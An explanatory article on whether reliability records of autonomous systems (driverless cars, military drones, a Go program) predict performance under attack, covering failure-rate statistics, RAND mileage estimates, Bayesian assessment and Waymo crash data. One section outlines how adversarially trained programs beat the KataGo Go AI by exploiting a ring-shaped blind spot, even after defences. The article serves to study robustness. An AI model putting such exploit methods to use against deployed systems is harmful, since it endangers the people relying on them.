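# Evidence for the reliability of autonomous systems that face adversaries

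## What a reliability claim says, and what an adversary changes

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, air-defence batteries that can fire on their own, drones that steer themselves to a target and language-model agents that carry out tasks on a computer. A system's reliability is the probability that it does its task without failure over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. Engineers usually estimate it by counting failures in testing or in service, which works well as long as failures come from wear, weather, programming errors and bad luck.

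Some failures are caused deliberately. A thief may want a delivery robot to stop, and an enemy army wants a drone to miss. An adversary is a person or organisation that tries to make the system fail and can change method after seeing what works. Regulators, armies and buyers therefore need to know whether a system's good record in ordinary use is evidence of how it will perform under attack. It is often weak evidence because of what a reliability claim contains.

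### The five parts of a claim

A developer of driverless cars might claim, with 95% confidence, that its car has fewer than one injury crash per million miles on city streets, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 50 km/h and with the current software. This claim has five parts: the incident (an injury crash), the exposure (miles), the conditions, the rate and the confidence. If any of them is missing, the claim sounds much the same but commits the developer to almost nothing.

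An incident is an event that a stated rule counts as a failure or harm. Without the words "injury crash", the claim could refer to deaths, scratched bumpers or disengagements, the switches from automated to manual control that companies testing in California had to report. Even a clear rule can group different kinds of failure together. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor, a program that checks each move the car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous move. Their example is a log of 50,000 decisions with two errors of each kind. A coarser log that recorded only "four failures" would also be compatible with four missed dangers, and Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to use such records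 cautiously can still reach "dangerously optimistic" conclusions. Deciding what counts as an error is also hard. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, that does not prove braking was necessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention, using a model that may be wrong.

Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts failures, and the failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. A count alone, such as "three crashes last year", doesn't give a rate, because it could describe ten cars or ten thousand. The unit of exposure also matters. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, give the example of the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Its natural exposure is the number of times it is needed, because a decade without emergencies provides no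 evidence of whether it works.

For a vehicle, the conditions are usually its operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which its maker intends it to work. Salako and Muhammad define theirs narrowly: city driving by day on dry roads, at intersections with signals, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. They treat the neighbouring speed band as a separate case. If a claim omits the conditions, easy motorway miles can hide a poor record in town. The same care applies to the benchmark, which is the rate the system is compared with, such as that of human drivers on the same streets. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the validity of comparing crashes per mile still depends on geography, operating conditions and how the analysts built the benchmark.

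Without a rate, the claim is only that the car seldom crashes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard vocabulary for the field, requires a specification to give the acceptable frequency and severity of failures, for stated classes of faults and a given environment of use. The classes of faults are easy to overlook, but a system that anyone can stop with a laser pointer can fully meet a specification that covers only accidental faults.

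Confidence in a rate depends on how much data supports it. A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. One crash in a million miles and 100 crashes in 100 million miles give the same rate, but if crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% interval is about 0.03 to 5.6 crashes per million miles for the small record and 0.8 to 1.2 for the large one. The small record could come from a car that crashes five times as often as the invented claim allows. Even the large record does not support "fewer than one", which is why researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that proving a car safe would take so many miles.

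### Why past use stops predicting future use

People use reliability figures from past operation to forecast future reliability, which works only if future inputs resemble past ones. Engineers call how often each kind of input occurs in use the operational profile. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives an example from nuclear applications, where random tests that follow the operational profile can justify a stated probability of failure per demand with a stated confidence. Salako and Muhammad also rely on a stable profile, and they concede that their assumption of independent decisions is approximate at best, because each moment in traffic affects the next.

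Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) doubt that sampling can work at all for advanced autonomous systems. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, they argue that there are too many possible combinations of inputs, memory contents and missions, and that nobody knows the distribution to sample from, "even in the absence of an adversary". That seems too strong for a taxi fleet, which samples its own profile by driving the same streets every day, but it is much more convincing for a machine that spends years in storage before it is used in war.

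An adversary undermines the forecast most directly by choosing the inputs. A pattern of light that confuses a camera once in a billion frames barely raises the failure rate in ordinary use, but a person who has found the pattern can show it to every camera that passes. *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 essay by Anderson and Needham, compares writing security software to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In their comparison, ordinary reliability engineering deals with Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident.

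Their account of a British bank shows how a single discovery spreads. The bank wanted its cash machines to work overnight while the mainframes were busy, so it stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He then taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually had to move to fully online processing. Honest withdrawals would not have exposed this flaw, however many there were, because honest customers do not rewrite their cards. Littlewood and colleagues expect the same pattern more generally, with failures arriving in clusters because some weaknesses make further breaches easy after the first. Fleets of identical machines make the clusters worse, and Sparrow and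 colleagues warn that autonomous machines which share a design and training are likely to fail in the same ways and may all do so at the same time.

An average also hides when failures happen. A radio link that drops out for one hour a year is available 99.99% of the time. An outage caused by bad weather will probably fall when nobody needs the link, but an opponent will time it for the hour the attack begins. Schneier, in his foreword to *Security Engineering*, adds that such an opponent makes things fail at the worst time "again and again".

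Attackers also learn, even from failure. Littlewood and colleagues describe someone guessing passwords from a finite list who, after many wrong guesses, has not broken in but has information worth selling. Attackers drop methods that seem exhausted and invent ones that neither they nor the owner had imagined, so security never has the fixed operational profile on which reliability statistics depend. The best argument against making too much of this, from the same paper, is that nature also produces surprises, and to the owner both kinds are inputs that nobody had thought of. If many attackers come one after another, each making a small effort, the owner may reasonably treat their successes as random events with a steady rate. This is plausible for nuisance attacks by unconnected people but hard to believe of an army that collects reports of what worked and issues new instructions.

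### Separating attacks from ordinary failures

A system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, and its clean record then reflects the absence of attackers. They propose to keep two quantities apart: how many breaches result from a given amount of attacking effort, and how much effort attackers spend over time. Counting attacks in place of effort gives a simple version:

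total failure rate = ordinary failure rate + (attacks per unit of exposure × probability that an attack succeeds)

Suppose a car has one ordinary incident per million miles and faces 0.1 attacks per million miles. Half of the attacks succeed, and each successful attack causes one incident. The total is 1 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 1.05 incidents per million miles. If attacks rise to 20 per million miles, the total becomes 1 + (20 × 0.5) = 11, more than ten times as high, even though the car and its software haven't changed.

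The operator could not have foreseen the danger from the peaceful record. Over 100 million miles the car would have had about 105 incidents instead of 100, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, since the 95% interval around a count of 100 runs from 81 to 122. The operator also could not have precisely estimated the probability that an attack succeeds. Those miles would have included about ten attacks, and even if the operator had recognised every one, five successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true probability anywhere between roughly 0.2 and 0.8.

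Testers can attack the system themselves and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker gets the intended result. This lets them estimate the last term of the formula without waiting for real attackers. They cannot learn the frequency of attacks by testing the system, because it depends on who wants the system to fail. For this reason, Littlewood and colleagues prefer to describe security as resistance to a given amount of attacker effort, which comes closer to a property of the system itself.

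One weakness of the formula is that its terms move together, since people attack more where attacks work. Analysts of terrorism have long used a similar product, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, to set priorities for protecting American infrastructure. Cox (2008) argues in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the limitations of such methods can undermine their use in deciding where to spend money. Suppose half of a fleet runs software that fails in 90% of attacks and draws 20 attacks per million miles, while the other half fails in 10% and draws none. Multiplying the fleet's average attack frequency (10) by the average of the two failure probabilities (0.5) gives 5 successful attacks per million miles, but the true figure is 9. The formula is exact only if one averages the success probability over the attacks that people actually make, and those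 change as soon as attackers learn what works. The jump from 1.05 to 11 in the example is therefore somewhat low, because it holds the success probability at 0.5 while the number of attacks rises.

### Average use, known attacks and attackers who adapt

"The system is reliable" can thus mean that the system seldom fails in observed use, that it withstands a fixed list of attacks, or that it withstands an attacker who studies it and adapts. Evidence for one of these claims can be excellent even when the others are false. The board game Go is an unusually clear example.

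KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it, and that program won more than 97% of its games. It won by luring KataGo into blunders rather than by playing Go well, and human experts could learn to do the same without a computer. The main trick involves a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo misjudges. KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report that the defended version never lost to the original attacker. A tester with a fixed list of attacks would have recorded a success rate of 0% and stopped. Tseng and colleagues kept training the attacker against the defended version, using 8% of the computation that the defence had taken, and its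 win rate went back up to 92% with only a slight variant of the old trick.

A more thorough defence did little better. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker to beat the program and the program to beat the attacker. The final program could beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing budget, still won 81% of its games when the program searched a moderate amount before each move. The defences had some effect. Longer search makes the program harder to beat, and the best attack on the May 2024 version of KataGo won 56% of games at a very high search setting, well below the first attack's win rate against the undefended program.

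The meaning of these percentages depends on the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what the adversary knows, wants and can do. In the Go experiments, the attacker wants to win and can feed any position to the program's neural network and see the response, but cannot look inside the network. The attacker also practises against a frozen copy for as long as the budget allows. Few people could practise like that against a driverless taxi, because its operator would notice and change the software. An army that captures an intact drone comes closer to these conditions.

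A claim about adaptive attackers therefore needs its own version of the five parts. Its conditions should include the threat model, and it should count attempts or effort instead of miles. Littlewood and colleagues define R(e) = P(E > e), where E is the effort the next breach will require and R(e) is the probability that an attacker has not yet got in after effort e. They leave open whether R(e) falls to zero as effort grows without limit. If it does, no system is "secure against adaptive attackers" unless the claim sets a limit on effort. Tseng and colleagues supply one by reporting the computation used alongside each win rate. Effort is harder to measure for human attackers, because it mixes money, time and skill. Littlewood and colleagues suggested experiments with "tame" attackers for this purpose, and *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues,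 1995) describes two that investigated how to measure effort and reward.

In tests of this kind, one working attack refutes a claim of robustness, whereas a failed attempt shows only that these testers, with this budget, did not succeed. Anderson and Needham recall that a flaw in one well-known security protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped to design, for seventeen. Both protocols consist of a handful of messages and are far smaller than the software of a car.

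When counting failures cannot establish that a system is reliable enough, engineers use an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is dependable enough for a stated use. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, build theirs from claims, evidence and the arguments connecting them. They start by replacing vague claims such as "the system is adequately safe" with claims precise enough for evidence to support or refute. Sparrow and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous military systems. They cite a precedent in explosives, where the armed forces accept probabilities of catastrophe below one in a million, although no test programme could confirm them directly. The precedent is only partly applicable,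 because autonomous military systems also face adversaries who look for gaps in the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for this by requiring the case to address whether the system will stay trustworthy as threats evolve. They also want engineers to review the underlying hazard analysis periodically, and whenever a safety-related component changes or someone identifies a new threat or vulnerability.

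## RAND's calculation of the miles needed to prove a car safe

From 2009 to 2015, the cars in Google's driverless project drove about 1.3 million miles in automated mode and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. But road deaths are rare per mile driven. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cover 1.3 million miles without a death almost 99 times in 100, so Google's record could not show whether its cars were more or less deadly than human drivers.

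In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars must drive without a failure to show that their failure rate is below some benchmark. They also calculated how far the cars must drive for testers to estimate that rate precisely, and how far to show that they fail less often than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock chose simplifications that keep the mileages as low as possible, but for deaths the results still range from hundreds of millions of miles to hundreds of billions.

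### Driving without a single death

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a death in every mile. The probability of getting through one mile without a death is R = 1 − F. If the miles are independent, the probability of getting through n miles without a death is R^n.

A tester can use this to rule out bad cars. If R^n is 5%, a car with failure rate F would manage n clean miles only once in 20 attempts. When a car does manage them, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its true rate is no higher than F. With C for the confidence, the relation is

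C = 1 − R^n

and solving it for the distance gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For the death rate of human drivers, R is 0.9999999891. The numerator is ln(0.05) = −2.996 and the denominator is about −0.0000000109, so n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. At 95% confidence, dividing three by the failure rate gives a good estimate of n.

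The human death rate has risen since then. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees, report 39,345 deaths for 2024, or 1.20 per 100 million miles. With that higher rate, the formula gives 250 million miles, 25 million fewer than with the earlier rate.

The choice of confidence level matters more. At 99% confidence, the 2013 rate requires about 422 million miles. At 50%, a level carmakers sometimes use for components, it requires 64 million. The required mileage also depends on the target death rate. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, a 2025 paper, sets a target of half the human rate of 1.42 deaths per 100 million miles, then doubles the resulting mileage as a safety factor, for a total of 844 million miles. The formula also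 works for trials instead of miles, so 29 test firings without a failure would support a claim that a weapon is 90% reliable.

Even a car much safer than human drivers could fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would pass only 5% of the time, a car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and a car ten times as safe would pass about three-quarters of the time. If one death occurs, the tester can continue, but the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles.

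### Measuring the rate and beating human drivers

Since real cars will have fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock next calculate the miles needed to estimate the fatality rate. If testers count x deaths, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96√x deaths to either side of x, which is 1.96/√x as a share of x. To know the rate within 20%, testers need 1.96/√x = 0.2, so x = (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to count that many, which would take the fleet of 100 cars about 400 years.

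Halving the margin of error from 20% to 10% requires four times as many deaths, and so four times as many miles. A safer car also needs more miles for the same precision, because deaths are rarer. A car with half the human death rate would need 17.6 billion miles, rather than 8.8 billion, to reach the 20% margin.

For the comparison with human drivers, testers don't need a precise rate, only good evidence that it is below 1.09. Kalra and Paddock suppose that the car's true rate is 20% lower, at 0.872. They then give two answers, 5 billion miles and 11 billion, and later authors have not always explained which one they were using. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, cites 5 billion, whereas the summary table in the RAND report has 11 billion. Both numbers appear in the report and again in the journal version, so the second is not a correction of the first. They come from one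 formula:

n = L × ((1.645 + z) / (H − L))²

H is the human rate and L the car's true rate, both per mile. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and z depends on the chosen power of the test, meaning how often it should succeed when the car really is better. With z = 0 the result is 5 billion miles. Over that distance the car would have about 43 deaths on average and human drivers 54, and 43 is also the highest count at which the tester can rule out the human rate. The actual count will exceed 43 about half the time, so the test has only an even chance of showing that a car that is truly 20% better is better at all. Raising the power to 80% means setting z = 0.842, which gives 11.3 billion miles, the figure that anyone planning a test should use.

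The formula behind the 11 billion miles tests only whether the car is better than human drivers by any margin, assuming the true margin is 20%. Driving that far would therefore not prove a 20% improvement, although the summary table describes the result as showing that the failure rate "is 20% better". For a true margin of 5%, the requirement is 215 billion miles.

Young objects that such formulas rely on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Using an exact method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes, he finds that the requirement is typically "only in the millions" of miles, although it is 1.9 billion for Sweden, where human drivers have very few fatal crashes. He is right about the approximation, but it makes little difference to the estimates of 5 and 11 billion miles, which involve about 43 and 99 deaths. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend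 it only for counts above 30. For much safer cars, the formula gives too few miles. For a car 80% better than human drivers, it gives about 177 million, less than the 275 million needed even with no fatal crashes. Young's figures are lower mainly because he asks how few miles are enough if the cars have hardly any fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock's first question is close to this, and their answer is also in the millions.

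### Why injuries need fewer miles

People report about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, roughly 70 times the number of deaths. All three mileages are inversely proportional to the human rate, so for injuries each of them is about 70 times smaller. These are Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths, injuries and crashes, all at 95% confidence:

| Purpose of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
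|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is below the human rate, if the car is 20% better (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision of an estimate depends on the number of incidents. Ninety-six injuries are as informative about the injury rate as 96 deaths are about the death rate, and they occur much sooner. Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, according to company figures in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That distance is enough for every injury and crash entry in the table but none of the death entries.

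Injuries are an imperfect substitute, because a driverless car could have fewer minor crashes than human drivers but more of the worst ones. The human benchmark is also less certain, because drivers do not report every injury or crash. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the true human rates may be closer to 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A company that records every crash would look worse than it should when compared with drivers who report only half of theirs.

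### What the calculation assumes

The formulas are short because they assume that the failure rate is constant, that failures are independent from mile to mile, that the system does not change, and that the test roads are representative of the roads where the car will later drive. Each assumption is roughly reasonable for a finished car in ordinary traffic. They become less reasonable when the software is updated, and even less so when someone attacks the system.

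Using the same R for every mile assumes a constant rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, defend this assumption as a first approximation even for a car whose driving software keeps learning. They argue that a simple, separate safety system that can stop the car may determine how often errors end in a crash, and that this system stays the same. They concede that new driving software will produce new errors for the safety system to handle. A new attack can also raise the rate suddenly, even if the software has not changed. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes, but their formulas have no term for them.

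If failures on separate miles are independent, the tester can multiply their probabilities. Cars that share software tend to fail in the same ways, so testing 100 of them gives less evidence than 100 independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that assuming independence can lead to extremely optimistic claims for systems that act on demand, though it does not always do so. Attacks can make failures much more dependent than shared software alone does. A fleet that drives 275 million miles a year at the human death rate would have about three deaths a year. If someone exploited a flaw common to the whole fleet and killed 30 people in an afternoon, that would equal about ten years of deaths at that rate.

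In the journal version, Kalra and Paddock add that developers will fix shortcomings as they find them during testing, which may mean that the cars need still more miles, because they have changed since the test began. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn against assuming that a repair leaves a system at least as safe as before. A repair can introduce a new fault, there is no limit to how bad that fault may be, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure. This is a problem for operators under attack, who need to patch quickly even though every patch replaces the software that drove the miles counted so far.

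Kalra and Paddock want test miles to match human driving in climate, terrain and congestion. If 10% of human miles are in snow, 10% of test miles must be too. Actual fleets don't keep to a fixed mix. Scanlon and colleagues describe a driverless service in San Francisco that began in relatively safe parts of the city. After its commercial launch, it did more of its driving in dense, riskier areas, and the crash rate expected of human drivers on the same streets rose to over 30% above the county's average. An analyst who knows where the cars drove can correct for this, but no one can make the same correction for attacks, because they have no fixed share of the miles to reproduce.

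### Software that must almost never fail

The problem of too little test time is older than driverless cars. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for such software. It would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so they calculate that testers running a single copy should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is still far too few for a good estimate.

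The target for cars is modest compared with the aircraft figure. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is one death in about 3.7 million hours. A large taxi fleet can drive enough hours to test whether its cars match that rate, but only after they are already carrying passengers. No realistic fleet could drive enough hours to test cars against the aircraft figure.

Butler and Finelli also examine two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults before the software was good enough, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because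 the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less.

The other way is redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together much more often than independence implies. Testers cannot rule out such joint failures at the low rates that matter. Two versions might fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence predicts, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

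### Bayesian methods and the problem of the prior

Engineers usually know something about a car before its first test mile. They have reviewed the design, run simulations and perhaps proved that some simple parts work as specified. Bayesian methods can use this knowledge, which the RAND formulas leave out. An assessor first states how probable different failure rates are (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the test results. The result is the probability that the car is safe enough, whereas the 95% in the RAND calculation means that an unsafe car would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test.

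Littlewood and Strigini show how little a clean test adds when the assessor starts from ignorance. After a failure-free period t₀, the probability of surviving a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A car with 275 million death-free miles therefore has only an even chance of driving another 275 million before its first death. An assessor who wants to conclude more than this from a short test must already believe strongly that the system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants to show, with a 1,000-hour test, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. They conclude that this person essentially has to start out believing it.

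Few people could defend a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for only a partial statement of prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Many priors fit this statement, and their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

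For a test without deaths, the worst prior is simple. It puts 90% on a car exactly 100 times safer than human drivers. The other 10% goes to a car very slightly worse than human drivers, because among unsafe cars that one is the hardest to expose. The odds in favour of the safe car are then 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. The distance is

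n = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, must multiply them by 171, and therefore needs 476 million miles.

The main objection is that most of the confidence comes from the prior. In the favourable example the prior odds are nine to one, and the driving only doubles them, because a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the 69-million-mile test 47% of the time. An assessor who started out 95% confident would not need to test the car at all.

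Even the 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying the simple safety system and checking how often systems verified in the same way later turned out to be free of faults. Littlewood and Strigini had already shown that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor who started from ignorance should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give 90%. But if success means a car 100 times safer than human drivers, confirming a single success would take about 27 billion miles of driving without a death. A simple shutdown device may have a long enough record to support the 90%, but driving software based on machine learning does not.

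The method does at least require more miles when an assessor's optimism proves wrong. Zhao and colleagues consider the RAND report's claim of a 20% improvement for cars that have had 43 deaths. With the same 90% prior, supporting the claim takes 79 billion miles, against 5 billion in the RAND calculation, because a car 100 times safer than people would very rarely have so many deaths. No amount of driving without deaths can support a claim of more than the hundredfold improvement in the prior.

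Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much an old software version's record can count toward proving a new one. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million clean miles. If engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million. If they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. The old version needed fewer because its calculation started from a strong belief in the hundredfold target, whereas the new version's starts only from the belief that it is no worse than its predecessor. The same figures apply when a fleet moves to a new city.

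Driving among attackers can be treated like driving in a new city, and an especially bad one. Few assessors could be confident that streets with attackers are no more dangerous than streets without them. In this model, with a 90% prior, if the assessor's confidence that attackers add no danger is 10% or less, the guaranteed confidence in the car's safety under the new conditions is zero, however many clean miles it has driven in either place. This is because the assessor's only reason to trust the car in the new conditions is their similarity to the old ones. To claim anything about attacks, the assessor needs separate prior evidence about them, for example from tests in which skilled people try to make the car fail.

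## Waymo's crash record against human drivers

Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless project, has now driven far enough for its injury crash rate to be compared with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, about 200 times as far as Google's cars had driven by 2015. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million of those miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the rate is 0.01 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21.

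These differences are large, and researchers outside the company have also found that its cars crash less often than people do. The size of the advantage is less certain because it depends on what counts as a crash and which human driving is used for comparison.

### Results by city

Waymo publishes its results on a web page called the Safety Impact Data Hub, along with files others can use to repeat the calculations. All rates in the table are crashes per million miles, and the human benchmarks exclude freeways.

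| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, human benchmark | Serious-injury or fatal crashes, Waymo | Serious-injury or fatal crashes, human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
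| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo's injury rate is only slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high there as in Phoenix. At the benchmark rates, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over Waymo's miles, more than half of them in San Francisco. Without San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%.

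San Francisco's benchmark is high partly because Waymo's analysts weight the human crash rate in each small area by the miles Waymo's cars drove there. This is fairer than using a citywide average because it corrects for the fleet's move into denser, riskier streets, but it cannot correct for other differences, such as time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and the public figures for human mileage are annual averages, so the analysts cannot match the hours when people and Waymo's cars were on the road.

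The method has been peer-reviewed in a study covering fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), analysed 56.7 million miles through January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes than human drivers. They did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes with other vehicles were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

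The newer figures show a similar pattern. At the benchmark rates, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's cars had 15. The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 of these, against an expected 169.

### What counts as a crash

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, under its Standing General Order of 2021. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and order recalls, and it did not require companies to report mileage, so the reports alone cannot be used to calculate crash rates. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies do not, according to *Waymo's driverless cars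 crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of research at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

The order applies to crashes in which the automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact, so a company cannot leave out a crash because a test driver took over at the last moment. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical impact with the car, minor or alleged damage, and any incident to which the car had allegedly contributed. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS summary, found reports of cars that ran over small debris or were struck by the arm of a parking gate.

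An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 introduced a $1,000 reporting threshold for crashes that cause only property damage. Companies must still report crashes below the threshold if only one vehicle was involved or if the automated car hit another vehicle or an object. Waymo (2025) objects that no human crash statistics follow such a rule, and it stopped comparing its total number of crashes with a human benchmark. The amendment does not affect the comparisons of crashes that involve injuries or airbag deployments, because companies must report those regardless of the cost of the damage.

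Waymo estimates from its sensor data that in 41% of the reported collisions, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Such collisions usually cause dents and scratches at worst. The estimate excludes collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who can be injured even when the car barely slows.

Human crash statistics come mostly from police reports, and NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. For crashes with only property damage, Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that 60% go unreported in one place and 69.7% in another, which helps explain why its analysts put little trust in benchmarks for minor crashes.

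Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars without a driver crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. Counting all 372 usable reports of Waymo crashes would raise its rate to 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate, but that comparison is misleading because it includes Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police.

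For injury crashes, Waymo adjusts the human figure instead. Nationally, an estimated 68% of these crashes are reported to the police, so Waymo divides the reported rate of about 2.56 crashes per million miles by 0.68 to get its benchmark of 3.77. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo concedes that underreporting may differ between cities and that it has no simple way to calculate a confidence interval for the national estimate. It does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags for underreporting, so they probably make human drivers look somewhat better than they are.

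### One crash, two crashed vehicles

When two cars collide, a police database records one crash and two crashed vehicles. A driverless fleet's crash rate normally covers only its own vehicles and miles, so it is a rate of crashed vehicles per mile. Comparing this with human crashes per mile makes the fleet look worse than it is.

Waymo illustrates the error with two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. If a driverless car also travels 100 miles and then collides with a car outside its fleet, its record of one crash in 100 miles is the same as each human driver's. An analyst who compares its rate of 1 with the human rate of 0.5 will wrongly conclude that it crashes twice as often.

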